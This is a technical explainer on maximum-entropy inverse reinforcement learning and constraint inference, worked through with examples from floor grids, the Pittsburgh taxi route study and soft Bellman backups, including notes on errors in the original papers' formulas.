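# Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning as a basis for inferring safety rules from demonstrations

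## What it means to infer a rule from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for inferring what someone was trying to achieve from records of what they did. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a numerical score and searches for behaviour that earns a lot of it, while inverse reinforcement learning infers the score from the behaviour. Some researchers use these methods to infer prohibitions as well as goals. Much of their work builds on maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which selects the goals and prohibitions that make the recorded behaviour most probable.

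An observer might watch a person cross a room from the door to a desk many times over several days. The direct route crosses a patch of darker floor, and each time the person walks around it, which takes longer. If the observer knows that the person wants to reach the desk quickly, they will soon conclude that the patch is off limits. They can infer this because the person could have taken a shorter route and did not, even though nobody told them about the rule and they never saw anything happen on the patch. Without knowing the goal, the observer would have little evidence of a rule, since someone strolling around the room would also miss most of the floor.

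Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe an earlier method by Chou and colleagues that follows this reasoning closely. It samples routes that would have scored better than the recorded one. Those routes must then include something off limits that the recorded route does not, but we can't tell from this alone what it is.

Demonstrators may also avoid a place by chance. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, simulated two kinds of walker on a six-by-six grid of tiles. One preferred grass, the other preferred rock, and neither could enter water. From twenty unlabelled walks, ten of each kind, their program correctly marked the water tiles as forbidden, but it also marked several ordinary tiles that no walker had happened to visit. The program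 adds an unvisited tile to the forbidden set whenever doing so raises the probability of the recorded walks by more than a chosen threshold, and with so few walks, some harmless tiles met that condition.

### Describing the walk

Researchers model such cases as Markov decision processes (MDPs) so that they can calculate with them. Suppose the room's floor has 21 square tiles, in three rows of seven. The door is at the left end of the middle row and the desk is at the right end. The dark patch covers the middle three tiles of that row.

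A *state* is the situation as far as the model describes it, here the tile the person stands on. An *action* is a choice the person has in that state, here a step up, down, left or right. A *transition* is a move from one state to the next, and the model gives each one a probability. A step to the right always leads to the next tile on the right if the floor is dry, but might do so only nine times in ten if it is slippery. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the person got there.

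A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state, for instance "at the door, always step up; in the top row, always step right until above the desk". A *trajectory* is one complete sequence of states and actions, such as one walk from door to desk. A *demonstration* is a recorded trajectory used as evidence, and the *demonstrator* is the person who produced it.

A *feature* is a measured property of a state or action. The floor example needs only two features, steps taken and steps onto the patch. The straight walk takes six steps, three of them onto the patch. The shortest detour takes eight steps, none of them onto the patch. A *reward* is a number attached to states and actions, and the usual assumption is that the demonstrator seeks a high total. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the reward as a weighted sum of features,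 R(s) = w · φ(s), where φ(s) lists the feature values in state s and w lists the weights. With a weight of −1 on steps and 0 on the patch, the straight walk earns −6 and the detour earns −8.

An MDP consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. Most versions add a starting point and a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less, but the floor example doesn't need discounting. A person acting on the reward above would walk straight over the patch, but the person in the room never does, so something is missing from the model.

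### A price or a prohibition

One repair is to add a penalty p for each step onto the patch. The straight walk then earns −6 − 3p, so the detour wins whenever p exceeds two thirds, which fits every recorded walk. But a penalty is a poor translation of "never enter this area", because a person can accept a penalty when the alternative is worse. Suppose p is 1 and a moved bookcase makes the detour twenty steps long. The straight walk now earns −9 and the detour −20, so the model predicts that the person will cross the patch, whereas someone under a real prohibition would take the detour. A much larger p would prevent this, but the demonstrations can't show that p is that large, since for a perfect route-planner the eight-step detours fit a penalty of 1 and a penalty of 1,000 equally well.

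A *hard constraint* is a state, action or feature that may never occur. A *soft constraint* is either a penalty, which a large enough gain can outweigh, or a limited budget, which allows some use. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) puts the budget form and the hard form into one formula. Each state and action has a cost, and the expected total cost of a trajectory must stay at or below a threshold ε. When ε equals the lowest possible cost, usually zero, the constraint is hard. When ε is higher, the constraint is soft, and some trajectories may exceed the threshold as long as the average does not. On the floor, suppose each step onto the patch has a cost of 1. The person never enters the patch if ε = 0, but may cut straight across on one trip in ten if ε = 0.3, because each crossing takes three steps and the average cost per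 trip is then 0.3.

Scobee and Sastry argue that a hard constraint is the more natural way to express the rule that a car must not hit pedestrians. In their example of what constraints add to a model, a generic car model might allow speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s², but a particular road has a speed limit of 100 km/h and a particular engine cannot manage more than 4 m/s². The mathematics treats both limits the same way, although one is a law and the other is a physical limit of the engine. This matters when inferring safety rules from behaviour, because a demonstrator who never does something may be forbidden to do it or merely unable to.

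Representing safety rules as penalties is harder when there is more than one task. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) acknowledges that a learned reward can penalise unsafe behaviour implicitly, but treats explicit safety constraints as essential for what is learned to carry over to new tasks. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) shows that in some constrained problems, every reward that standard inverse reinforcement learning can infer allows an optimal policy that is unsafe. It also shows that a single penalty that works for several tasks may not exist, even when the observer knows the reward for each.

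### The inverse problem

A machine that infers a reward from demonstrations, instead of copying the actions, can use that reward in situations the demonstrations did not cover. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a robot that learns to drive across a city from an expert's routes. Copied turns do not help the robot at an intersection the expert never visited, but a learned preference for faster roads with fewer stop signs still applies there.

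The problem predates the name "inverse reinforcement learning". In 1964 the engineer Rudolf Kalman posed it for control laws, the formulas that turn a machine's measured state into a command, such as how far to move a rudder. He asked which measures of performance a given control law optimises. Obermayer and Muckler (1965), in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, applied the question to people steering by hand. They noted the difficulty that any control system, even an unstable one, is optimal under some loss function. Like Kalman, they narrowed the question drastically, to linear systems with constant coefficients, a single control variable and quadratic measures of performance. Their data on human operators were inconclusive.

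*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) posed the problem for MDPs as finding a reward for which a given policy, known directly or through trajectories, is optimal. Many rewards can still fit the same behaviour. If every reward on the floor is zero, then the straight walk, the detour and standing at the door all day each earn 0. Every policy is then optimal, so the reward does not explain why the demonstrator chose the observed one. Ng and Russell called this "degeneracy" and proposed choosing, among the rewards that fit, one that makes the observed policy outperform the alternatives by as much as possible. This is a sensible heuristic, but the demonstrator's real reward may not have this property.

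More walks across the same floor would not remove the ambiguity. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how much of it remains when the observer knows the policy perfectly, for a demonstrator who picks better actions more often without always picking the best. Applied to this floor, their result leaves 21 numbers in the reward free, one for each state. The reward consists of 84 numbers, because there are 21 states with four actions each. The policy supplies only 63 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each state must add up to one. Also observing a demonstrator with the same reward on a sufficiently different floor can determine the reward up to an added constant.

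Abbeel and Ng avoided this difficulty by not trying to recover the true reward. Their method compares policies by their *feature expectations*, the average total of each feature that a policy collects. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, two policies with the same feature expectations have the same expected reward under any weights, including the demonstrator's unknown ones. If the feature expectations are within a distance ε of each other and the weight vector has length at most 1, the expected rewards differ by at most ε.

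The algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy and looks for the weights under which the demonstrator beats it by the widest margin. It then computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the collection, and looks for weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy collected so far. The search stops when the widest margin is ε or less, at which point some mixture of the collected policies comes close to the demonstrator's averages. Abbeel and Ng say that the weights found along the way need not be the true ones.

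Matching averages is also ambiguous. A person can pass the patch by the top row or the bottom row, and both walks take eight steps, none on the patch. A policy that always takes the top row therefore has the same averages as one that always takes the bottom row, or one that picks a row at random at the door, whatever the odds. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, in *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, point out that many different mixtures of policies will match the averages of an imperfect demonstrator, and that Abbeel and Ng offer no way to choose among them.

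The choice can matter a good deal for safety. Suppose the person always took the top row because the bottom row was also off limits. Neither feature records this, so a machine that matched both averages exactly might still take the bottom row half the time. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee weakens in proportion to the part of the reward that the features miss, so it offers little reassurance when that part is a prohibition.

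### Ranking the candidates

If both the goal and the rule are unknown, a dislike of the patch and a ban on it explain the detours equally well. Liu and colleagues explain that methods for inferring constraints therefore usually take the task reward as given and infer only the constraints. This assumed reward is called the *nominal reward*. In the floor example, it is −1 per step.

The observer also has to specify the *hypothesis set*, the candidate rules from which the method chooses. The set can be continuous. For example, the penalty p for a step on the patch may be any number from zero upwards, and a program can adjust it in small steps (gradient search). The set can also be a finite list, such as "nothing is off limits", "the patch is off limits" and "the bottom row is off limits". If the list is short enough, a program can score every entry.

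Each of the 21 tiles is either off limits or not, so there are about 2.1 million possible rules. One recorded detour along the top row touches nine tiles. If the demonstrator obeyed the rule, none of those nine can be off limits, which leaves 4,096 rules. By the argument from better routes, at least one of the five tiles between door and desk must be off limits, or the demonstrator would have gone straight, but this removes only 128 more. Logic alone still allows 3,968 rules, including one that bans every tile the demonstrator did not touch.

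Probability can rank the candidate rules that the recorded behaviour does not logically exclude. The *likelihood* of a rule is the probability of that behaviour if the rule were in force. Robohub's *Learning preferences by looking at the world* describes a crude way to test candidate rewards along similar lines, by simulating what the person would have done under every possible reward and comparing each outcome with what the robot sees, but calls it completely intractable. The *prior* is how probable the observer thought each candidate was before seeing any behaviour, and the *posterior* is how probable it is afterwards. Bayes' rule gives the posteriors by multiplying each prior by its likelihood, then dividing by the total so that the results add up to one.

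Suppose there are two candidates, "no rule" and "the patch is off limits". The person would go round the patch on every trip if it were off limits, and on one trip in five, from habit or inattention, if there were no rule. The observer sees three trips, each with a detour. The likelihood of "no rule" is then 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, and the likelihood of the ban is 1. If the observer believed beforehand that one such patch in ten is off limits, multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.9 × 0.008 = 0.0072 for "no rule" and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 for the ban, so the posterior probability of the ban is about 93 per cent. After a single detour it would have been 36 per cent.

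Scobee and Sastry give all candidate constraints the same prior, so the most probable rule is the one with the highest likelihood. This favours broader bans, as long as no demonstration breaks them. If every recorded walk took the top row, a ban on the patch and the whole bottom row has a higher likelihood than a ban on the patch alone, because it leaves fewer other routes to share the probability. The harmless tiles that Shah and colleagues found marked as forbidden are errors of this type.

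The "one trip in five" figure above was invented, and a real method has to compute such figures from the nominal reward. If the method assumed that the walker always takes the best route, a single detour for any passing reason would refute the hypothesis that there is no rule. People make mistakes and respond to things the observer cannot see, so the method needs a model in which worse routes are less probable but still possible. The maximum-entropy distribution of Ziebart and colleagues is one such model.

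## Taxi routes in Pittsburgh and the first maximum-entropy model

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) built the model in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to predict the routes taxi drivers take. Drivers often disagree about the best route. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), a companion paper on the same taxi data, reports a survey in which 21 students chose among seven routes between two familiar places. No route got more than eight votes under any of six conditions, such as rush hour or fresh snow.

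For the main study, the researchers gave GPS loggers to 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh for 12 weeks. The drivers had between one month and 40 years of experience, and they covered over 100,000 miles in more than 3,000 hours. A program matched the GPS readings to a road map and split the record at long stops into about 13,000 trips. The researchers discarded roughly 30 per cent of the trips as too short, too circular or too noisy. They trained the model on a fifth of the rest and kept the other 7,403 trips for testing.

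The researchers treated the road map as a Markov decision process with over 300,000 states, one for each road segment, and 900,000 actions, one for each move from a segment to the next. Each action has only one possible outcome, so a driver who turns left always ends up on the road to the left. The trip ends at the destination, where the driver incurs no further penalty. Destinations differ from trip to trip, but the researchers assumed that preferences among roads do not, so they could use one set of weights for every trip.

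Each route has 22 features. Some measure the miles driven on each type of road, in each speed band and on roads with each number of lanes. The others count how many times the route goes straight, left, right, hard left and hard right at intersections.

### The least committed distribution

Like Abbeel and Ng, Ziebart and colleagues wanted a model whose feature averages match the demonstrator's, but even an absurd model can meet that requirement. In the companion paper's example, a driver covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month. A model could match both totals by circling the interstate for 136 miles and crossing 12 bridges on one trip, and avoiding interstates and bridges on all the others.

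From all the distributions that match the averages, Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy. The entropy of a distribution P over paths is

H(P) = −Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ),

where ζ stands for a path and the sum runs over all paths. Entropy is zero when one path is certain and highest when all paths are equally probable. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, mention a formal justification for this choice. Suppose an adversary may pick the true distribution from all those that fit the data, and the observer pays a penalty of −log P for each outcome, where P is the probability the observer gave it. The maximum-entropy distribution then keeps the worst possible average penalty as low as it can be.

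Suppose three routes from a hotel to an airport differ only in their interstate mileage, which is 4, 2 and 0 miles, and a driver's trips average 3 interstate miles. Several models match that average. One assigns a probability of 50 per cent to each of the 4-mile and 2-mile routes, and has an entropy of 0.69. Another assigns 75 per cent to the 4-mile route and 25 per cent to the 0-mile route, and has an entropy of 0.56. Both give one route a probability of zero, although the average doesn't require this. The model with the highest entropy, 0.90, assigns 61.6 per cent to the 4-mile route, 26.8 per cent to the 2-mile route and 11.6 per cent to the 0-mile route.

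The general solution comes from the method of Lagrange multipliers, which attaches a price to each condition and so turns a constrained maximisation into an ordinary one. The expected features must equal the observed averages, f̃, and the probabilities must add up to one. Let f(ζ) be the list of feature totals for a path, θ a list with one multiplier per feature, and λ the multiplier for the sum of the probabilities. The Lagrangian is

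−Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ) + θ · (Σ P(ζ) f(ζ) − f̃) + λ (Σ P(ζ) − 1).

At the maximum, its derivative with respect to the probability of any single path is zero:

−log P(ζ) − 1 + θ · f(ζ) + λ = 0.

Solving for P(ζ) gives exp(θ · f(ζ)) times exp(λ − 1). The second factor is the same for every path and only has to make the probabilities add up to one, so the result is

P(ζ) = exp(θ · f(ζ)) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = Σ exp(θ · f(ζ)).

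The multipliers are now reward weights, and θ · f(ζ) is the total reward of the path. Paths with equal rewards have equal probabilities, and each extra unit of reward multiplies a path's probability by e, about 2.7. The exponential form follows from matching the averages and maximising entropy, without an extra assumption about drivers.

Z is the partition function, the sum of the exponentiated rewards of all the paths. In the airport example, θ is 0.417 per interstate mile, the three exponentiated rewards are 5.30, 2.30 and 1, and Z is about 8.61. Dividing 5.30 by 8.61 gives the 61.6 per cent probability of the 4-mile route. Because every path contributes to Z, raising one route's reward lowers the probability of all the others. Deleting forbidden paths from the sum adds hard constraints to the model and raises the probability of each remaining path.

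Z can be infinite on a road map with no limit on trip length. Suppose a driver can circle either of two blocks before setting off, at a cost of c per lap. There are 2ⁿ ways to drive n laps, each with weight exp(−nc), so together they contribute (2 exp(−c))ⁿ to Z. If c is less than log 2, about 0.69, this contribution grows with n and the sum diverges, even though the laps bring the driver no closer to the destination. Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2024) report this problem in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*. When they trained the model on Google's route data, the training loss jumped as costs came close to zero. They proved that the loss becomes infinite when the number of paths grows faster with length than the probability of each path shrinks. Ziebart and colleagues mostly avoided the problem in the taxi study by training on a fixed class of reasonably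 good paths, which limited the number of circular ones.

### Learning the weights

The weights that match the observed averages are also those that give the recorded trips the highest likelihood. For trips between one pair of endpoints, the average log-likelihood is

L(θ) = θ · f̃ − log Z(θ).

The derivative of log Z is Σ f(ζ) exp(θ · f(ζ)) / Z, which is the model's own expected feature total. The gradient is therefore observed minus expected features:

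∇L(θ) = f̃ − Σ P(ζ) f(ζ).

As a learning rule, this raises the weight on interstate miles when the drivers use more interstate than the model predicts and lowers it when they use less. In the airport example, a weight of zero makes the three routes equally probable, so the model's average is 2 interstate miles. The observed average is 3, so the gradient is 1. With a step size of 0.1, the weight becomes 0.1, the model's average rises to 2.26 and the gradient falls to 0.74. The weight stops changing at 0.417, where the model's average is also 3 miles.

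The companion paper uses costs instead of rewards, which reverses the direction of the update. Ziebart and colleagues explain that the program raises the cost of features it over-predicts and lowers the cost of those it under-predicts. Their printed update formula has the opposite sign, so anyone who implements the method should follow their explanation rather than the formula.

L is concave, so gradient ascent can't get stuck at a local maximum below the global one. The second derivative of log Z is the covariance matrix of the features under the model. Variances are never negative, so log Z curves upwards or is flat in every direction. L is a linear function minus log Z, so it curves downwards or is flat. Ziebart and colleagues loosely call the likelihood "convex" for deterministic MDPs, but the convex function is the negative log-likelihood.

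Concavity does not make the weights unique. In a sample driver record from the companion paper, the miles by road type (3.3 on highways, 2.0 on major streets and 0.3 on local streets) add up to 5.6, as do the miles by speed band and by number of lanes. Adding a constant to every road-type weight and subtracting it from every speed weight therefore changes no route's reward. So the taxi data can determine the probability of each route, but not how much of a mile's reward comes from the type of road and how much from its speed.

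### Adding up paths without listing them

The gradient requires a sum over all paths, and two choices at each of 20 successive junctions produce more than a million paths. Ziebart and colleagues compute the sum with a backward pass from the destination and a forward pass from the start.

Their illustration of route choice, with invented costs added, shows the procedure. Three routes lead from A to B. One is a direct road, and the other two share a road from A to a junction, C, then take separate roads to B. Suppose the direct road costs 2 and every other road costs 1, so each route has a reward of −2.

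The backward pass gives the destination, B, a value of 1. The value of any other place is the sum, over the roads leaving it, of exp(−cost) times the value of the place each road leads to. Two roads lead from C to B, so the value of C is 2 × exp(−1) = 0.736. The value of A is exp(−2) × 1 + exp(−1) × 0.736 = 0.135 + 0.271 = 0.406. Each value is the partition function for trips starting at that place. A driver's probability of taking a road is that road's share of the sum, so at A the direct road has probability 0.135 / 0.406, or one third, and the road to C has probability two thirds.

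The forward pass starts with a probability of 1 at A and sends it along the roads in these proportions. One third goes straight to B and two thirds goes to C, where it divides equally. The program then multiplies each road's expected use by the road's features and adds up the results to get the expected totals for the gradient. On a map with loops, it repeats each pass many times. The work grows with the number of roads times the number of repetitions, and this product is far smaller than the number of paths.

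The algorithm in the main 2008 paper needs some corrections. Its backward pass starts with a value of 1 at every state, so it also counts trips that haven't reached the destination when the repetitions end. In the companion paper, Ziebart and colleagues start with 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. The goal also needs a zero-reward loop back to itself, as in Barnes and colleagues' formulation, or the next repetition will overwrite its value with 0.

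The forward formula in the main paper has its indices reversed. It computes each state's probability from the states that follow it instead of the states that precede it, so taken literally, it would move the taxi backwards. The method also has a numerical problem, because values shrink exponentially with the cost of reaching the destination. At a cost of 1,000, a computer's standard number format rounds exp(−1000) to zero. Barnes and colleagues avoid this by storing the logarithms of the values.

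### Three equal routes

All three routes from A to B have the same reward, so the maximum-entropy model gives each a probability of one third. Ziebart and colleagues contrast this with an earlier model that divides probability separately at each junction, in proportion to exp(Q\*), where Q\* is the reward of taking a road and then following the best route onward. At A, both roads have a Q\* of −2, so each has a probability of one half. Drivers who head for C then divide equally again, so the direct route gets 50 per cent and the other two get 25 per cent each, despite their equal rewards. The earlier model's percentages would be different for the return trip from B to A.

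This is called label bias, a term from statistical models that label sequences such as the words of a sentence. Paths through areas with many branches lose probability because the model divides probability only among paths that share their earlier choices. The bias can give an inferior route the highest probability. If the reward of one of the routes through C rises by 0.1, the junction-by-junction model gives that route about 28 per cent and the direct route 47 per cent. The maximum-entropy model gives the improved route 36 per cent and each of the others 32 per cent.

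Label bias could mislead someone who infers preferences or rules from what people avoid. If drivers divide evenly among the three routes, the junction-by-junction model predicts more traffic on the direct road than there is, so an observer using that model will conclude that drivers dislike the road.

Counting whole paths can also give odd predictions. If the routes through C differ only in which side of a small square they pass, most people would regard them as one route, and a split of 50, 25 and 25 per cent is then arguably the better prediction. We therefore can't tell from the mathematics alone which model suits real drivers.

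### How much better the predictions were

Ziebart and colleagues compared their model with three others. The time-based model picks the fastest route from road speeds and learns nothing from the drivers. Maximum margin planning looks for costs that make the demonstrated route cost less than every alternative by a margin, and it assigns no probabilities to routes. The action-based model divides probability at each junction, as described above. The researchers tested the action-based model with both its most probable route and the lowest-cost route under its learned costs.

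Each model predicted the route of each test trip from its start and destination. The table gives the average share of the distance that the predicted and actual routes had in common, the share of trips on which at least 90 per cent of the distance matched, and the average log probability of the drivers' actual routes.

| Model | Distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log probability |
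|---|---|---|---|
| Time-based | 72.38% | 43.12% | n/a |
| Maximum margin | 75.29% | 46.56% | n/a |
| Action-based, most probable route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-based, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% | n/a |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

The maximum-entropy model did best on every measure, and Ziebart and colleagues report that the differences are statistically significant at the 1 per cent level. It matched 6.4 percentage points more of the distance than the time-based model, and about 730 more of the 7,403 trips. Most of that gain came from learning the drivers' preferences, which the action-based model also does. The maximum-entropy model beat the better action-based version by only 1.05 points of distance and about 165 trips.

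The gap in log probability looks larger. A score of −6.85 corresponds to a typical probability of about one in 940 for the route a driver took, and −7.91 to about one in 2,700. But Ziebart and colleagues trained their model on a restricted class of good paths, and they do not say whether they scored the action-based model on the same class. If the action-based model had to spread its probability over more paths, that accounts for part of the gap. They also say in one place that the score covers training trips and in another that it covers withheld trips. Barnes and colleagues describe the restricted class as a handful of candidate routes for the model to re-rank. That is hard to reconcile with a score of −6.85, since guessing at random among five routes would give −1.61.

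The difference between the two kinds of model looked even smaller in a later study with much more data. Barnes and colleagues compared them on Google Maps trips in nine metropolitan areas, counting a prediction as correct only if it matched the driver's whole route. With a simple linear reward, the maximum-entropy model predicted 45.21 per cent of car trips correctly and the junction-by-junction model 45.24 per cent. Giving the maximum-entropy model a far more flexible reward, with a neural network and a separate weight for every road segment, raised its accuracy to 50.07 per cent. A hybrid that sums over all routes for a limited number of steps and then assumes the best route from there reached 50.30 per cent. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may plan in a similar way, weighing many nearby options and approximating the rest.

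Richer features seem to have helped in Pittsburgh as well. The companion paper's model included the time of day, traffic reports and a separate cost for each road segment. It matched 82.6 per cent of the distance and 61.0 per cent of trips at the 90 per cent level. However, it was also trained on four fifths of the trips instead of one fifth, so the features may not explain all of the improvement.

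### Everything has a price

Ziebart and colleagues express their model's learned penalties in seconds, scaled so that a mile of interstate counts as about 55 seconds, the time it takes at 65 miles per hour. Each type of turn and road has its own penalty, and every road segment adds a fixed 1.4 seconds. A route of 50 short segments therefore gets 35 seconds more in fixed penalties than a route of 25 longer ones.

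With these costs the model can also infer where a taxi is going. After a driver has travelled from A to B, Bayes' rule gives each possible destination a posterior probability proportional to its prior times

Z(B to destination) / Z(A to destination).

The ratio is high when the trip so far was an efficient start towards that destination. In one example with five candidate destinations, a taxi had driven west. This made the three eastern destinations very improbable, and the relative probabilities of the other two depended mostly on the prior.

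The taxi model learned no prohibitions, and its only ones came from the map, which lists the turns a driver can make. Every path the map allows has a finite cost, and the exponential that converts cost into probability is never zero, so each of these paths keeps some probability. Even road closures, which the companion paper took from live traffic reports, entered the model as features with a cost to be learned.

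When drivers never do something that the map allows, no finite cost for it fits the data best. The observed total for that feature is zero, while the model's expected total is always slightly above zero, so each gradient step raises both the cost and the likelihood. In practice, training ends at a finite cost because researchers limit the number of steps or add a term that discourages large weights. The learned cost therefore depends partly on those choices and is poor evidence of how large a saving would persuade a driver to do it.

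Barnes and colleagues found a case of this kind in Spokane, where Google's map marked a road as drivable although flexible posts blocked it. Drivers detoured through a drive-through lane. The model with a separate weight for each segment gave the blocked segment a large negative reward, which corrected the recommended route. A finite penalty was enough here, but if the detour were long enough, the same model would route a car into the posts.

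## Soft Bellman backups and decisions with uncertain outcomes

Every action in the taxi model has exactly one outcome, but many safety rules concern actions that only sometimes go wrong, such as crossing a wet floor or overtaking on a bend. Inferring these rules requires a model of how people choose when outcomes are uncertain. The usual model is a modified Bellman backup, the standard calculation for planning in a Markov decision process.

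### From a maximum to a soft maximum

The ordinary Bellman backup works backwards from the end of a task and computes two numbers. V(s) is the total reward the actor can expect from state s onwards, and Q(s,a) is the total if the actor takes action a first:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + E[V(s′)]

V(s) = max Q(s,a)

The first line adds the immediate reward, r(s,a), to the value of the next state, s′. E is the average over possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. The second line takes the highest Q among the available actions, which assumes that the agent never makes a mistake.

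The *soft Bellman backup* keeps the first line and replaces the maximum with the logarithm of a sum of exponentials:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + E[V(s′)]

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,a)

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s))

The sum runs over the actions available in s. The last line gives the policy π, the probability of each action. An action whose Q is one unit higher than another's is e times as probable, and subtracting V makes the probabilities add up to one.

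When every action has a single outcome, the soft Bellman backup is the backward pass of the taxi model in logarithms. In the example with three equal routes from A to B, the backward pass gave A a value of 0.406, whose logarithm is −0.90. The best route from A has a reward of −2. The logarithm is higher by 1.10, which is log 3, because there are three equally good routes.

V rises whenever an action is added, because exp Q is positive. With n actions, V lies between the highest Q and the highest Q plus log n, so ten equally good actions give a V 2.30 higher than one alone. Removing an action lowers V and raises the probability of every remaining action, so the backup can also score candidate constraints, as McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021) do in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*.

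Many versions include a *rationality parameter*, β, that controls how closely the soft maximum resembles the real one:

V(s) = (1/β) log Σ exp(βQ(s,a))

π(a|s) = exp(β(Q(s,a) − V(s)))

If one of two actions is worth 1 more than the other, the actor chooses it with a probability of 52 per cent when β is 0.1, 73 per cent when β is 1 and 99.3 per cent when β is 5. Doubling β has the same effect on the policy as doubling every reward, so behaviour alone can't distinguish a higher β from larger rewards. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) therefore treats the weight on a single feature as the actor's "rationality coefficient".

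When the observer already knows the reward and wants to infer a rule, the result depends heavily on β, which sets how carefully people are assumed to choose. The walker, for example, could cross the dark patch for a reward of −6 or go round it for −8. If, for simplicity, there is only one route of each kind and the patch is not off limits, the probability of a detour is 45 per cent with β = 0.1, 12 per cent with β = 1 and 0.0045 per cent with β = 5. With a prior of 10 per cent for a ban, one recorded detour raises the probability of a ban to 20, 48 or 99.96 per cent, respectively.

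### Deriving the backup from causal entropy

*Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) derives the soft backup from almost the same principle as the taxi model. Of all the policies that match the demonstrators' feature averages, it chooses the one with the highest causal entropy, which differs from the entropy used in the taxi model.

Gleave and Toyer show that the entropy of whole trajectories has two parts, uncertainty about what the actor will choose and uncertainty about which state will follow. On the taxi map, the second part is zero. When outcomes are random, maximising the total favours actions with unpredictable results. An action that leads to either of two states with equal probability adds log 2, about 0.69, to the entropy, even though the actor does not control which state follows.

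*Causal entropy* counts only the actor's choices:

H(A‖S) = E[−Σ log π(aₜ|sₜ)]

Here A and S are the sequences of actions and states, and the sum runs over the time steps. The probability of each action may depend on the states reached so far but not on later ones. Otherwise, the model would describe a walker who decides whether to cross a wet floor after finding out whether they will slip. For tasks with no end, *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) uses the long-run per-step average of the same quantity.

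The derivation again uses Lagrange multipliers. Let f(s,a) be the features of one step and f̃ the average feature totals in the demonstrations. The Lagrangian is

H(A‖S) + θ · (E[Σ f(s,a)] − f̃) + Σ μₛ (Σ π(a|s) − 1).

The multipliers in θ are the reward weights, so r(s,a) = θ · f(s,a). There is also a multiplier μₛ for each state and time step, which makes the probabilities of the actions there add up to one. Setting the derivative with respect to π(a|s) to zero and rearranging gives

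log π(a|s) = r(s,a) + E[Σ (later rewards − later log π)] − c(s),

where c(s) collects everything that is the same for all actions in s. If we call the first two terms Q(s,a) and call c(s) V(s), this is the formula for the policy. The probabilities must add up to one, so exp V(s) has to equal Σ exp Q(s,a), which is the soft maximum. V(s) is therefore the logarithm of the policy's normalising constant in state s.

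We still need to show that Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + E[V(s′)]. The steps after the current one contribute Q(s′,a′) − log π(a′|s′) to the expectation, where a′ is the next action. Since log π(a′|s′) equals Q(s′,a′) − V(s′), this contribution is V(s′), whichever action the actor takes. We can therefore use the backup to compute the normalising constants one time step at a time, starting from the end, without listing any trajectories. If every action has only one possible outcome, the constant at the starting state equals Z, the partition function of the path distribution in the taxi model.

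The learning rule is also the same as in the taxi model. For tasks without a fixed end, researchers usually multiply E[V(s′)] by a discount factor below 1. Gleave and Toyer explain that repeated backups then converge to a single set of values. Endless laps around a block can therefore no longer make the sum infinite.

Ziebart and colleagues proved that the worst-case guarantee for maximum-entropy predictions also holds for the causal version, in which the predictor sees events only as they happen. Ziebart's doctoral thesis (2010), *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, extends the approach to games with several players.

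In their 2010 paper, Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on a simulated helicopter with random disturbances. They generated five flights of 100 time steps by adding noise to the actions of a controller designed for hovering, then learned costs from the flights and computed the best controller for those costs. Maximum margin planning, one of the methods from the taxi comparison, did poorly because no set of costs made the noisy flights optimal. The controller based on the causal model did at least as well as the demonstrations under the true costs. The demonstrator was a program that made random errors, which suits the model, so flights by human pilots would have been a harder test.

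### A risky action

The 2008 taxi paper also gave a formula for random outcomes, although the taxi study didn't need one. The formula multiplies the exponentiated reward of each trajectory by the probability of the chance events along it. A year later, Ziebart and colleagues called this formula approximate, and *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the argument behind it as heuristic. A small invented example shows how much the formula can differ from the causal model.

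Suppose a worker can take a safe action with a reward of 0 or a risky one. The risky action earns +1 with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1, and β is 1. The 2008 formula averages the exponentials of the rewards:

0.9 × exp(1) + 0.1 × exp(−10) = 2.446

The safe action has a weight of exp(0) = 1, so the probability of the risky action is 2.446 / 3.446, or 71 per cent. The causal model averages the rewards before taking the exponential:

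Q(risky) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−10) = −0.1

The weights are now exp(−0.1) = 0.905 and 1. Their sum is 1.905, so V = log 1.905 = 0.644 and the probability of the risky action is 0.905 / 1.905, or 47.5 per cent. This probability seems more sensible because the risky action is slightly worse on average.

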